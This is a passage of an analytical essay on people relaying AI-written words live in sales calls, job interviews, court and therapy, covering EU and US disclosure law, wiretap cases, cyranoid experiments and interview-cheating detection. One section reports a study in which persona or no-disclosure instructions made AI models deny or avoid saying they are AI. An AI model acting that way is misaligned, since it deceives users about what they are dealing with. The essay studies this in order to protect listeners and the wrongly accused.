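Article 50(1) covers AI systems that interact directly with people. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market under their own name, must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. Most live relay is not covered because the interaction is indirect. The Commission's examples of indirect interaction include customer service staff who use AI tools to help them communicate, which is almost Owen's case, and output that a person passes on to someone else. Article 50(1) therefore requires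 the provider of Owen's tool to make sure that Owen knows he is dealing with AI, but it doesn't require the same for his customer.

The Commission doesn't let a company avoid disclosure just because a human could have stepped in. If a service mixes AI replies with human ones, it must disclose the AI replies unless humans have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the customer's main contact. In text chat, staff such as Alibaba's can send an AI suggestion with one click. If a worker in the EU did this without reading the suggestion, her customer could argue that he had been dealing with the AI. The argument is weaker on the phone, where Owen has to say all the words himself, though he could still say them without reviewing them.

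A different duty, in Article 50(4), requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission says the reviewer must know the subject and deliberately examine the substance, including checking the facts. Correcting the spelling or approving the text at a glance isn't enough, and any substantive AI change after the review cancels the exemption.

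Owen and Marta each answered a single listener, so their answers were not published. But suppose a city official answers residents' questions about a flood in a public online chat by pasting in an AI's replies. That text is published and of public interest. She has only a few seconds for each reply and can't check the facts, so the city would have to label the replies as AI-generated. If she read the same words to one resident over the phone, Article 50 would not require a label, even though that resident might be just as likely to act on them.

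Another part of the article does apply to some sales calls. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, including in real time. If Owen's software judged from the customer's voice that she was anxious, his employer would have to tell her about the emotion recognition, but not that the same software had written the reassuring answer.

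Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, including text. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. In June the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows companies how to meet the marking and labelling duties, but it doesn't cover the duty in Article 50(1). Someone who only hears Owen's voice can't detect a mark embedded in a text file.

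A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as deployers. The Commission's examples include students who use it to write their homework, and Marta could argue that applying for a job is personal too. Owen's employer can't use that exemption, and EU consumer law still forbids it to mislead customers about what a heater does. The customer is therefore protected against the false claim, but has little protection if nobody discloses that it came from an AI.

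### American state laws

California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive someone online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Owen is a person on the phone, so the law doesn't apply to him. Nor does it apply to Marta or a witness, because neither is selling anything or seeking votes. If a worker pastes AI replies into a web chat without reading them, a customer could argue that the posts are not the result of a person, but a court would have to stretch the definition to agree.

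Utah's law, passed in 2024 and narrowed in 2025, imposes two duties. A business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers must say so if a consumer clearly asks. People in state-licensed occupations, such as therapists and nurses, must disclose its use without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions. These include conversations that collect health information and give advice that someone might rely on for an important decision.

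Both of Utah's disclosure duties apply when someone is interacting with generative AI, which the law defines partly as having limited or no human oversight. A therapist who relays AI answers could argue that her patient was interacting with her and that she was overseeing the AI. The oversight argument is weak if she repeats the answers without judging them, but the patient was still talking to her. The duties therefore probably don't apply to people who relay AI output. The law is more useful for assigning liability, because a company can't defend itself against a consumer-protection claim by saying that generative AI made the statement.

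Maine's 2025 law prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into believing she is dealing with a human, unless they tell her she is not. Owen's customer correctly believes she is dealing with a human.

A California healthcare law comes much closer to covering live relay, because the duty to disclose depends on who or what generated the message. Since January 2025, clinics that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health have had to include a disclaimer, even in spoken messages, unless a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message. If a receptionist read out an AI's explanation of a test result that no professional had checked, the clinic would seem to owe the patient a disclaimer. If a nurse read it out, the exception would apply only if she had also reviewed it, and reading a sentence for the first time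 while saying it is hardly a review. Illinois restricts therapists' use of AI regardless of what they disclose.

Other legislatures could copy California's approach, because a law about AI-generated messages can cover a human who speaks them. Laws about interacting with AI nearly always don't apply to that person.

### Asking "Are you an AI?"

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, propose building disclosure into the model itself, so that it clearly states it is an AI whenever a user directly asks whether it is an AI or a human. A model trained to answer truthfully should do so wherever someone uses it, including on a website where the deployer has left off a label or on a phone call, which has no screen to show one. The model could still play a role. It may say yes when asked "Are you a maths tutor?", because an AI can be a tutor, but not when asked "Are you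 a human?"

The researchers, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models in text and two of those also in voice. They asked each model about its identity in 20 ways, under 35 sets of instructions, and repeated every combination ten times. They counted only a clear statement that the model was an AI as disclosure, so the reply "Nah, I don't really 'identify' as anything" did not qualify.

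When the instructions described a helpful assistant, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, though one, from Hume, did so much less often. Giving the model a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut the rate to below 50% in most of the text models. When the instructions forbade the model to say it was an AI, every text model disclosed less than 1.5% of the time. Adding an instruction to always disclose when asked raised the rate, but not above 25%. The tests used single questions in English, and the rates may have changed because newer models have replaced several of those tested, including GPT-4o. The results still show that a deployer could easily switch off disclosure in these models.

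The EU has adopted part of the idea. The European Commission expects providers to make sure their interactive systems disclose what they are when someone asks. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure on request can't help people who never think to ask.

A model that always answers truthfully when asked if it is an AI doesn't help much in live relay either. If Owen's customer asks whether she is talking to a real person, he can truthfully say yes. His software may also pick up her question and put "I am an AI assistant" on his screen, but only Owen sees this, and he can ignore it.

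The customer would find out about the AI only by asking Owen whether software is suggesting his answers. Owen could lie, but some people who would stay silent about a tool won't deny using it. Applewhite and Ms Jones both admitted having AI tools open, but they were dealing with a court, and a salesperson on commission may be less frank. A developer could extend the proposal by training its models not to suggest a false denial when a transcript shows that the listener has asked about AI, so that Owen would have to make up any lie himself.

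### Consent to the software's listening

Software that suggests replies in a spoken conversation usually captures the listener's voice. She may have a right to know this, even if nobody has to tell her who composes the replies.

US federal law generally allows someone to intercept a conversation if one party to it consents, unless the purpose is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. The stricter California Invasion of Privacy Act forbids recording or eavesdropping on a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and also forbids intercepting messages in transit. If Marta's interviewer were in California, Marta's own consent to her software might not be enough.

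In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to companies including Verizon and Home Depot sued Google over its Cloud Contact Center AI, the kind of tool that call-centre staff use for live relay. According to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024), the callers alleged that the software can begin a call as a virtual agent and, once a human worker takes over, keep recording and analysing the conversation to support her.

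The court dismissed the first complaint in June 2024 but let an amended version go ahead in February 2025. The central question was whether Google was a third party to the calls or just supplied a tool, as the maker of a tape recorder does. The judge held that Google could count as a third party if it was capable of using the conversations for its own benefit, whether or not it did so. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) warned businesses that buy such software to consider the ruling.

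The parties have since argued about consent. In June 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss a third amended complaint, saying the companies had told callers they used outside providers "to record and assist with customer service calls", according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). The callers responded that Google needed consent of its own and couldn't rely on those companies' policies. The motion was still pending on 10 September, when Google filed its reply, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026).

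Other courts have reached varied results, two of which Farley and Saladrigas (2026) describe in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*. In *Valencia v. Invoca*, a federal court in California also applied the capability test, and let callers sue a company whose software analyses customer calls. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a similar claim brought under federal law alone. It reasoned that listening and transcribing were essential to the defendant's phone service, and so were covered by an exception for what a provider does in the ordinary course of its business.

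In *Guerra v. Papa John's* (June 2026), a judge in California held that one section of the state's privacy law covers calls between landline, cellular and cordless phones, but not calls to staff who answer on internet-connected computers. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for companies defending such claims, welcomes the result but still advises them to tell callers about recording before a worker joins the line. The ruling does not affect the sections at issue in *Ambriz*.

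The case closest to Marta's is *Chamberlain v. Granola*. Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that Granola's meeting assistant allegedly takes audio straight from the user's microphone and speakers, and so doesn't appear as a participant in the call. The plaintiff says the company advertises this as an advantage. Granola offers ways to notify other people, such as a message in the meeting chat, but the user has to turn them on. Granola takes notes, while Marta's tool composes answers, but an interviewer could object to either because she couldn't consent to software she didn't know was there.

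*Valencia* and the 2025 ruling in *Ambriz* decided only whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, could support a claim, not whether the companies broke the law. The rulings give companies a reason to warn callers, but a warning about recording may not mention live relay. A caller who hears that an outside provider will "record and assist with" her call is unlikely to guess that software might write the worker's sentences. Wiretap law is also little help when the relayer types the question himself, as Applewhite and Declan's therapist did, because no software has captured the listener's voice.

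### Why relayers stay silent

The law seldom requires relayers to mention the AI, so most of them can choose whether to do so, and they have a strong reason to stay silent. In thirteen experiments reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than someone who didn't. The tasks ranged from writing messages to analysis and creative work, and those disclosing included managers, professors and investment funds. In one experiment, students trusted a professor about 16% less when the professor disclosed using AI to grade their work.

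The effect appeared with different wordings of the disclosure, and whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate. The researchers attribute it to a sense that using AI is not a legitimate way to do the work. None of the experiments involved live relay, where the listener might react more strongly because she thought the reply was the speaker's own.

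Schilke and Reimann also found that trust falls further when a third party reveals the AI use than when the user admits it. This gives relayers some reason to be open, but only if discovery is likely enough. Suppose admitting to AI lowers a customer's trust in Owen by 16 points and being found out lowers it by 40. If trust is all he cares about, he does better to stay silent as long as the chance of discovery is below 40%, and on most sales calls it is probably much lower.

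Honest relayers are also at a disadvantage to secretive ones. If Marta tells the interviewer about her software and another candidate hides his, the interviewer may trust him more, although he has behaved worse. Candidates who don't use AI can't prove it by saying so, because those who do use it can lie. A compulsory disclosure rule would reduce honest relayers' disadvantage only if relayers expected to be caught breaking it.

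Lower trust isn't always harmful. Owen's customer trusted an answer that nobody had checked, and would have been safer trusting it less. But if people react more to whether AI seems legitimate than to whether the answer is reliable, disclosure may also make them reject good answers from a careful worker. Disclosure would be more informative if the worker said both that an AI had composed the answer and whether she had checked it.

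### Four possible rules

Legislators, courts and employers could ban live relay, or they could require disclosure when the listener asks, at the start of every conversation, or only when the listener relies on the words being the speaker's own. The table shows how each rule would apply to a witness, a job candidate, a salesperson and a disabled person who uses AI to speak.

| Rule | Witness | Job candidate | Salesperson | Disabled speaker |
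|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Protects her own account | Suits a test of unaided ability | Deprives customers of some quick, correct answers | May prevent her from taking part |
| Disclosure on request | Comes too late if nobody asks | Works if the interviewer asks the right question | Informs customers who care | Lets any stranger question her |
| Disclosure at the start | Lets the judge stop her | Lets the interviewer set terms | Easily becomes a notice nobody hears | Forces her to reveal a disability |
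| Disclosure when the listener relies on the words being the speaker's own | Required, but doesn't make relay acceptable | Usually required | Seldom required for plain facts | Seldom required if she means what she says |

A ban is right for witnesses, because a relayed answer isn't the witness's own memory, even if it is disclosed. Elsewhere a ban is often excessive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customers got help faster when support staff were given suggested replies, and a ban would take that benefit away. It could also leave Lena, Owen's colleague who can't speak, unable to do her job. In the United States, it could conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled staff and applicants.

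Disclosure on request burdens few people, since only those who care about the answer have to hear it. But it works only if the listener suspects something and asks the right question. A rule could solve the second problem, though not the first, by requiring an honest answer to what the listener evidently wants to know. Someone who asks whether she is talking to a real person usually wants to know whether a person is thinking about her problem, so Owen should tell her that he is real but that software suggests some of his answers.

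Disclosure at the start works well when the listener can set terms. If Marta says she has an AI tool open, the interviewer can ask her to close it or change the questions. It works less well on sales calls, where a company would probably add a sentence to its recorded greeting and customers would stop noticing it. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness", and considers it too vague to inform anyone when a website makes only a general statement that its services use AI. Even a customer who listened to the greeting wouldn't learn that nobody had checked the claim about the heater's switch.

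A disabled job candidate would be worse off under the same rule. Before making a job offer, American employers generally may not ask whether an applicant has a disability. If the rule required her to begin by explaining why software composes her sentences, she would have to disclose a disability the employer isn't allowed to ask about, and she might lose some of the interviewer's trust.

The reliance rule fits these differences best. A listener relies on words being the speaker's own when she treats them as evidence about him, for example of what he remembers, knows or can do. Marta's interviewer does this with almost every answer. Owen's customer doesn't do it when she asks the price, but she would if he read out "I have one in my daughter's room". Lena's device expresses what she wants to say, so a listener who takes the words as hers is not mistaken. In a spoken English test, however,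 the examiner would be judging the wording itself, so Lena would need to agree the use of her device with the exam board beforehand.

A serious drawback of this rule is that the relayer has to decide whether the listener is relying on her in this way, and she has an interest in deciding that the listener isn't. Regulators and organisers could settle most cases in advance by presuming such reliance in interviews, exams, therapy and testimony, and no such reliance when support staff answer factual questions. A disabled speaker could agree an exception with the organiser without announcing it to everyone present.

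The rule also doesn't protect the customer who bought the heater, because she wasn't relying on the answer being Owen's own work. She needed a separate warning that nobody had checked the answer, and his employer should require such a warning for claims about safety.

Witnesses should therefore be banned from using the tool, the reliance rule with these presumptions should apply to everyone else, and a listener who asks should always get an honest answer. Whoever decides to use the tool should be responsible for disclosure. On a sales call that is the employer, which should write the notice and train its staff to answer questions about it. In an interview it is the candidate. Vendors should make disclosure easy by showing a notice to everyone on a video call unless the user turns it off, which would reverse the default that the plaintiff in *Chamberlain* complains about. A candidate who turned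 the notice off could not then plausibly claim that she forgot to mention the tool.

A disabled witness needs an exception to the ban, but it should be narrow, because a device that predicts whole answers could put words into her account. Something similar happened with facilitated communication, in which a helper supported a disabled person's hand or arm at a keyboard. Researchers tested the method in the 1990s and found that the helpers were producing the messages without realising it. The witness should tell the judge and the other side about the device before she testifies, so that they can agree on settings that help her spell out and speak her words but don't suggest what happened.

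## Whether listeners and software can detect it

A rule that relayers must disclose their use of AI has little effect if nobody can tell when they break it. Experiments in which people secretly speak someone else's words suggest that listeners rarely notice.

### Milgram's cyranoids and their replication

Stanley Milgram's cyranoids, people who repeated words that a hidden helper sent to an earpiece, seem to have fooled everyone who met them. *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (Corti, 2015) describes two of Milgram's pilot studies. In one, 20 people each talked with an adult whose words Milgram was supplying, and none agreed afterwards that their partner had been repeating radio messages. In the other, panels of teachers questioned boys of 11 and 12 to judge their intelligence. Milgram supplied the boys' answers, but the teachers believed the boys were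 speaking for themselves. Milgram reported no comparison group for the adult conversations and only anecdotes about the teachers. He died in 1984 without formally publishing either study.

Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie repeated both of Milgram's experiments with tighter controls in *Revisiting Milgram's cyranoid method*. In one, 40 adults each spent ten minutes talking with a 26-year-old man about anything they liked. He spoke for himself with half of them, and with the other half he repeated the words of a 23-year-old woman in another room. Nineteen of the 20 who heard his own words agreed that he had spoken his own thoughts, as did 17 of the 20 who heard hers. Nobody thought he was repeating words sent to him by radio.

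In the second experiment, panels of three to five people spent 20 minutes questioning either a 12-year-old boy or a 37-year-old professor about science, literature and politics. The boy and the professor each gave his own answers to some panels and repeated the other's answers, heard by radio, to the rest. This made four groups of 18 people. Even when a questionnaire suggested that the speaker had been repeating radio messages, only one person in each group agreed, and two of those four people had heard a speaker who was giving his own answers.

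Jarrett (2015), in *No one noticed when this man's speech was fed to him*, reports that the panels rated the professor less favourably when he was speaking the boy's words. They apparently found his answers poor and marked him down for them, without suspecting that the answers were someone else's.

According to Discover Magazine's *Cyranoids*, the participants had never met the speaker or the hidden helper, so it is unclear whether friends or family would have noticed. This matters little for interviewers, examiners and most customers, who usually don't know the relayer either. A patient who has seen the same therapist for years might be more likely to notice.

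### When a person speaks a chatbot's words

Corti and Gillespie then replaced the hidden helper with a chatbot to make an echoborg. Their paper *A truly human interface* (2015) reports three experiments, each comparing people who read the chatbot's replies on a screen with people who heard a woman speak them.

In the first experiment, 41 people questioned two partners for ten minutes, knowing that one was a chatbot and the other a human. All 21 who read the replies identified the human correctly. Having a person speak the replies raised the chatbot's average rating for seeming human from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 10, but 18 of the 20 listeners still identified the human correctly.

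In the second experiment, the researchers told 58 people that their partner was either producing a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from a chatbot. Of the 30 people who read them, 11 thought that a human was pretending, compared with 22 of the 28 who heard the woman speak them face to face.

The third study is the closest to live relay, because nobody mentioned chatbots beforehand. Its 41 participants expected a ten-minute chat with another volunteer. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who had read the replies said they felt they had been talking to a computer, compared with 3 of the 20 who had met the woman. However, 15 of those 20 suspected that she had been acting or giving scripted answers, perhaps partly because they knew they were in an experiment.

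Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *Offscreen and in the chair next to you*, looked at how these participants described their partner. People who read the replies often used words such as "computer" and "robotic". Those who met the woman called her "awkward" and "shy", and three called her "autistic". She typically took four to six seconds to reply, and her answers often made little sense. Listeners noticed these oddities but attributed them to her personality or a disability.

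The chatbots, Cleverbot, Mitsuku and Rose, could not keep track of a conversation. In one of Corti and Gillespie's examples, a puzzled listener says "Sorry?" and the chatbot replies "I forgive you." A current language model would rarely make such a mistake, so someone relaying its output gives a listener much less to notice.

### Evidence from newer models

People no longer reliably recognise a chatbot even when they are looking for one. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted by text with a human and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a human-like persona, they picked it as the human 73% of the time. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes the persona as an introverted young person who knew internet slang, and reports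 that the figure fell to 36% without the persona. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, models have also passed as human in 15-minute conversations.

Other research has found differences that people can still notice. *Why AI Conversations Still Sound Fake*, from Neuroscience News, reports that models imitate their conversation partner too closely, misuse small words such as "well" and "like", and handle greetings and goodbyes badly. These clues are probably weaker in live relay, because the relayer adds her own greetings and hesitations.

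In early 2024, interviewing.io, a company that runs practice interviews for software engineers, carried out the nearest thing to an echoborg experiment with a modern model. According to Mroczka's *How hard is it to cheat in technical interviews with ChatGPT?*, the company told candidates to rely on ChatGPT and told interviewers that the study was about types of question. It obtained 32 usable interviews. None of the interviewers mentioned cheating, though they had several chances to raise concerns. They were confident in 72% of their hiring decisions, and one suggested that the company take on a candidate as an interviewer.

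When a candidate did badly because he didn't understand ChatGPT's answer, the interviewer blamed a lack of practice. Corti and Gillespie's participants had made a similar mistake about the woman.

The interviews had sound but no video, no real job was at stake, and the company had chosen candidates who thought they could cheat without being noticed. It also did not ask interviewers directly whether they suspected cheating. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often interviewers would notice on an ordinary video call, but it does show that experienced interviewers can miss relayed answers when nothing prompts them to look.

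### Signs that have exposed relayers

Interviewers catch some candidates who use AI. The Pragmatic Engineer published a survey of 63 interviewers, most of them at large technology companies. Of those at large companies, 81% had suspected a candidate of using AI to cheat and 31% had caught one. In Fortune's *Elon Musk's xAI cofounder calls out cheating interviewee* (2024), Greg Yang says a candidate's use of Claude was "way too obvious". Interviewers can learn the signs only from the people they notice, so the familiar signs mostly describe people who relay AI output clumsily.

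| Sign | How it can expose relay | Why it is getting weaker | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar pause before every answer | The tool needs time to process each question | Faster models shorten the wait | Translating mentally, or waiting for live captions |
| Reading | The eyes follow lines of text, and the wording is formal | Answers can appear over the video call itself | Reading notes, or reciting a rehearsed answer |
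| Stray sound | A voice leaks from an earpiece or phone | Silent text now arrives quickly enough to replace speech | Hearing-aid feedback, or a bad connection |
| Visible hardware | A display lights up or reflects in a lens | Smart glasses look increasingly ordinary | Prescription glasses or a hearing aid |
| Failure on follow-up questions | The speaker doesn't understand her last answer | The model can answer the follow-up within seconds too | Nerves, or a lapse of memory |

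Speed probably affects pauses more than any other sign of relaying. In *Interview Cheating in 2026*, Vijayvergiya (2026) tells interviewers to watch for a delay of four to five seconds that doesn't vary with the difficulty of the question. Vijayvergiya calls this pattern "mathematically impossible" for a genuine speaker, but a deaf candidate who waits for captions could produce it honestly. Relayers' delays vary as well, since Vijayvergiya's own estimates for capturing a question, generating an answer and reading it add up to between 3 and 6.5 seconds.

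The delay has not disappeared, though. *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) tested software that suggested questions and comments to interviewers during live interviews. One version took 1.9 seconds on average to generate a suggestion, and the other took 3.3. Even short delays could make the conversation awkward, and some good suggestions arrived after the conversation had moved on. A listener may well notice such a pause but still can't tell what caused it.

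Signs of reading are ambiguous too. In *Do Cheaters Prosper?*, a paper from the interview-software company HireVue, Papa and Cornell (2025) say that people who read aloud tend to use longer, more formal words and fewer fillers such as "um". Well-prepared candidates do that too. SHRM's *When candidates can fake skills* says that interviewers used to notice a second monitor or repeated glances away from the camera, but candidates no longer need either when the answer appears in a hidden window.

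Follow-up questions worked best at exposing a relayer who had only one prepared answer. But current tools keep a transcript and can generate a defence of what they supplied a minute earlier. Relaying is harder when an interviewer asks the relayer to perform a task, such as correcting a program while explaining each change, because she has to understand the tool's instructions well enough to carry them out.

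### What software can detect

Software can detect patterns that a busy interviewer would miss, but its success depends heavily on how people use AI. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested existing detectors on written survey answers in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*. The detectors readily recognised text produced by simple uses of AI, but their performance fell towards chance when an AI agent imitated a whole respondent with a consistent persona.

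Wang and colleagues combined clues from a respondent's behaviour across the survey, which raised a standard accuracy score, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, by an average of 0.14 over the best existing detector. Software has less reliable text to work with in a spoken interview, because the relayer may change the wording and the transcription may contain errors.

Other systems monitor behaviour instead of words. In *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics*, Akçapınar (2025) counted how often 52 students selected text, right-clicked or left the exam page, then grouped students with similar totals. Akçapınar treated these actions as suspicious but did not confirm that any of the students had cheated, and a student may select a line of text simply to keep her place.

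### Fabric's 38.5%

Fabric, a company that conducts job interviews with AI and sells cheating detection as part of the service, has published an estimate of how common relaying is. Its co-founder, Vijayvergiya (2026), reports in *State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026* that the software flagged 38.5% of 19,368 interviews held between July 2025 and January 2026. The rate was 48% for technical jobs and 12% for sales jobs, and 61% of the flagged candidates scored high enough to pass.

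Fabric's 38.5% figure counts candidates its software flagged, not confirmed cases of cheating. The software combines more than 20 signals, such as response times and wording, into a probability of cheating, and the company counted everyone above 40%. If those probabilities are accurate, a candidate who scores 41% is more likely to be honest than not. Yet Vijayvergiya (2026), in *How Employers Are Trying to Fight Cheating During Interviews*, describes the 38.5% as "Actually detected cheating". The count also includes cheating other than live AI relay, since 3% of the cheating that Fabric reports involved help from another person.

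Fabric says its software detects cheating in 85% of cases, but the report gives no false-alarm rate, the share of honest candidates whom it wrongly flags. Without that, nobody can work out how many candidates cheated. The flags come from cheats whom the software catches and honest people whom it flags by mistake, so:

**true share = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)**

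The hit rate is the share of actual cheats whom the software flags. If the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the result is (38.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or about 45%. The table shows how much the result depends on the missing figure.

| Assumed hit rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Share of candidates who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | About 45% |
| 80% | 25% | About 25% |
| 85% | 5% | About 42% |
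| 85% | 25% | About 23% |
| 85% | 38.5% | None |

Another of Fabric's figures might narrow the range. Vijayvergiya (2026), in *How Candidates Cheat in AI Interviews (And How to Stop It)*, says the flag rate rose from 9% in July 2025 to 45% by September. If the software wrongly flagged 25% of honest people, it could hardly have flagged only 9% of everyone in July. The false-alarm rate was therefore at most about 9%, if the software, its threshold and the mix of candidates stayed the same. With a hit rate of 85%, the true share would then be roughly 39% or higher, close to Fabric's headline figure.

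But Fabric doesn't say whether its clients or software changed over those two months, so the fivefold rise could partly reflect new clients or a change to the software. In its main report, Fabric describes the same rise as threefold. It also lists gaze patterns among the software's signals, but later says it doesn't rely on gaze detection. Fabric could resolve much of the doubt by running the software on interviews held in a supervised room where nobody had access to AI, and publishing how many it flagged.

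HireVue, which also sells interview software, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Papa and Cornell say that only a small minority of candidates cheat, and they base this partly on average scores, which did not rise after ChatGPT appeared. Their evidence is no stronger than Fabric's. They tested ChatGPT-3.5, which is now very old, and its answers mostly earned average marks, so many candidates could have relayed them without moving the average. Both companies also have an interest in their conclusions, Fabric in alarming clients and HireVue in reassuring them that its interviews still work.

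### What a flag means for one person

Even fairly accurate software can wrongly flag many people when few are cheating. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 interview candidates relay AI output, and that the software catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will miss 20 relayers and flag the other 80, along with 45 of the 900 honest candidates. More than a third of the 125 people flagged will be innocent.

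If only 20 of the 1,000 interviews involve relay, the same software will flag 16 relayers and 49 honest people, so three-quarters of its flags will be wrong. Most flags can therefore be wrong even when 95% of honest candidates pass. In an exam as large as South Korea's university entrance exam, wrongly flagging 1% of honest candidates would mean about 5,000 false accusations.

A second check helps if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose all 125 flagged candidates have a second interview, which also catches 80% of relayers and wrongly fails 5% of honest people. About 64 relayers and two honest candidates would fail both. But honest candidates who failed the first interview because of nerves may well fail the second for the same reason. If half of the 45 innocent candidates failed again, about 22 would still face an accusation.

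### Who is likely to be wrongly accused

False alarms will affect some groups more than others. Vijayvergiya acknowledges that rigid monitoring systems flag nervous people who look away to think, and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who fidget. Fabric claims to avoid this problem, but an employer can't check that claim without a false-alarm rate for each group.

Second-language speakers may pause to translate a question and answer in formal phrases they learned from textbooks. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven text detectors wrongly classified an average of 61% of English-test essays by non-native writers as AI-generated. Those detectors are old and essays aren't speech, but software that treats certain wording as typical of AI could make a similar mistake with a transcript of their speech.

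Some disabled people can look like relayers because they use similar equipment. A deaf candidate may read captions before replying. A blind candidate may listen to a screen reader through an earpiece, and software designed for people who look at the screen may be unable to interpret her eye movements. Many hearing aids connect to phones by Bluetooth, so an invigilator who scans for wireless devices may detect one. If the wearer had to take it out, she would be unable to follow the questions.

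People who speak or interact unusually are at risk of being mistaken for relayers, even if they use no equipment. Three of Corti and Gillespie's participants mistook a relayer for an autistic person. An interviewer who has been told to look out for relayers could easily mistake an autistic candidate for one.

Vijayvergiya advises employers to be suspicious of a perfect programming solution written with no deletions or pauses. That might catch someone copying from a hidden window, but it would also wrongly penalise a candidate who had solved similar problems many times.

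### What a fair accusation requires

An interviewer or examiner should treat a flag as a reason to investigate. Flanagan (2026), in *Fabric's Cheating Data Argues Against the Interview It Sells*, says that Fabric sends flags to a human reviewer instead of rejecting candidates automatically. That helps only if the reviewer can disagree with the flag. She should watch the recording before she sees the software's score, since someone who knows a candidate scored 80% may interpret every pause as confirmation.

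The candidate should then learn exactly what aroused suspicion, see the recording and have time to respond. A notice that "the system detected anomalies" is too vague to answer. Her explanation may involve a disability, so she should be able to give it privately to someone who isn't deciding whether to hire her. Employers and exam boards could prevent some of these disputes by asking everyone beforehand whether they will use captions, a hearing device or other equipment, and making sure its use doesn't trigger a flag.

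A person accused of relaying AI output can't prove that her screen had no hidden window. A supervised interview on the same subject is therefore fairer than asking her to prove her innocence, as long as she gets the same adjustments and isn't penalised for forgetting the exact wording of an earlier answer. Someone who neither chose the software nor made the accusation should decide the case, and the accused person should be able to appeal.

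Harsher penalties should require stronger evidence. A recruiter who is unsure can ask for another conversation, which does little harm to anyone. An exam board that may cancel a student's results or ban her for years needs something much stronger than unusual timing, such as a recovered device, its records or an admission. A vendor should not share an unproven flag with other employers, because one false alarm could then lose a candidate many jobs.

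### Changing the setting instead

Employers and exam boards can often avoid these disputes by making it harder or pointless to relay AI output. When detection is wrong, most of the harm falls on a few honest people, who may lose a job or a qualification. Changing the interview or exam setting usually places a smaller burden on everyone, and nobody has to guess from a candidate's eyes or pauses whether she is honest.

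When candidates must work unaided, the most direct change is to assess them in a supervised room. Staff can check for devices, and a pair of smart glasses is much better evidence than a four-second pause. Supervision still fails sometimes, as it did when Han Won-seok photographed his tax accountant exam in front of four proctors. Employers should also pay for candidates' travel and avoid checks that humiliate people who rely on medical devices.

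Writing custom interview questions is a less expensive defence, but the evidence for it is weaker than its supporters suggest. In interviewing.io's experiment, candidates using ChatGPT passed 73% of interviews with standard programming questions, 67% with slightly altered ones and 25% with custom ones. Mroczka concludes that companies should write their own questions. However, candidates not told to use ChatGPT passed 53% of interviews, mostly with standard questions, and they might also have done worse on custom ones. Models have also improved greatly since early 2024, so a question that ChatGPT couldn't answer then may be easy for a current model.

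Vijayvergiya recommends that interviewers ask about technology that doesn't exist, on the theory that an AI will invent an answer while an honest person will admit confusion. But a newer model may respond that the technology doesn't exist, and a nervous candidate may bluff because she assumes the interviewer knows better. The trick also requires the interviewer to deceive every honest candidate.

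Time limits have a similar problem. Papa and Cornell say that giving candidates little time to prepare makes it harder to consult ChatGPT, but that questions timed this way can't meet accessibility standards and penalise people who need adjustments. They also cite research in which time pressure made candidates more likely to misrepresent their abilities. They recommend using such questions only after careful thought.

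Asking candidates about their own work is more promising. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) argues that questions about a candidate's own decisions give better evidence of who did the reasoning than a series of questions with polished standard answers. Flanagan similarly wants employers to put a trained interviewer back into early rounds that AI now conducts, because a candidate can't answer a real follow-up question from a script. But some tools compose a new answer to each question, including follow-ups, so watching the candidate revise her own work is a better test.

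*Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* also recommends telling candidates in advance which tools they may use. If an employer openly allows AI, as Cristina Flaschen does in her coding test, nobody has to detect it in that part of the interview.

A witness can't openly relay AI output, so a court that suspects her of doing so secretly should hear her in a supervised room instead of relying on software to interpret her pauses on a video call. On a sales call, the employer already knows that its staff are relaying AI output, and it can compare the tool's log with the call recording to see what the tool suggested and what the worker said.

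## What live relay shows about keeping a human in the loop

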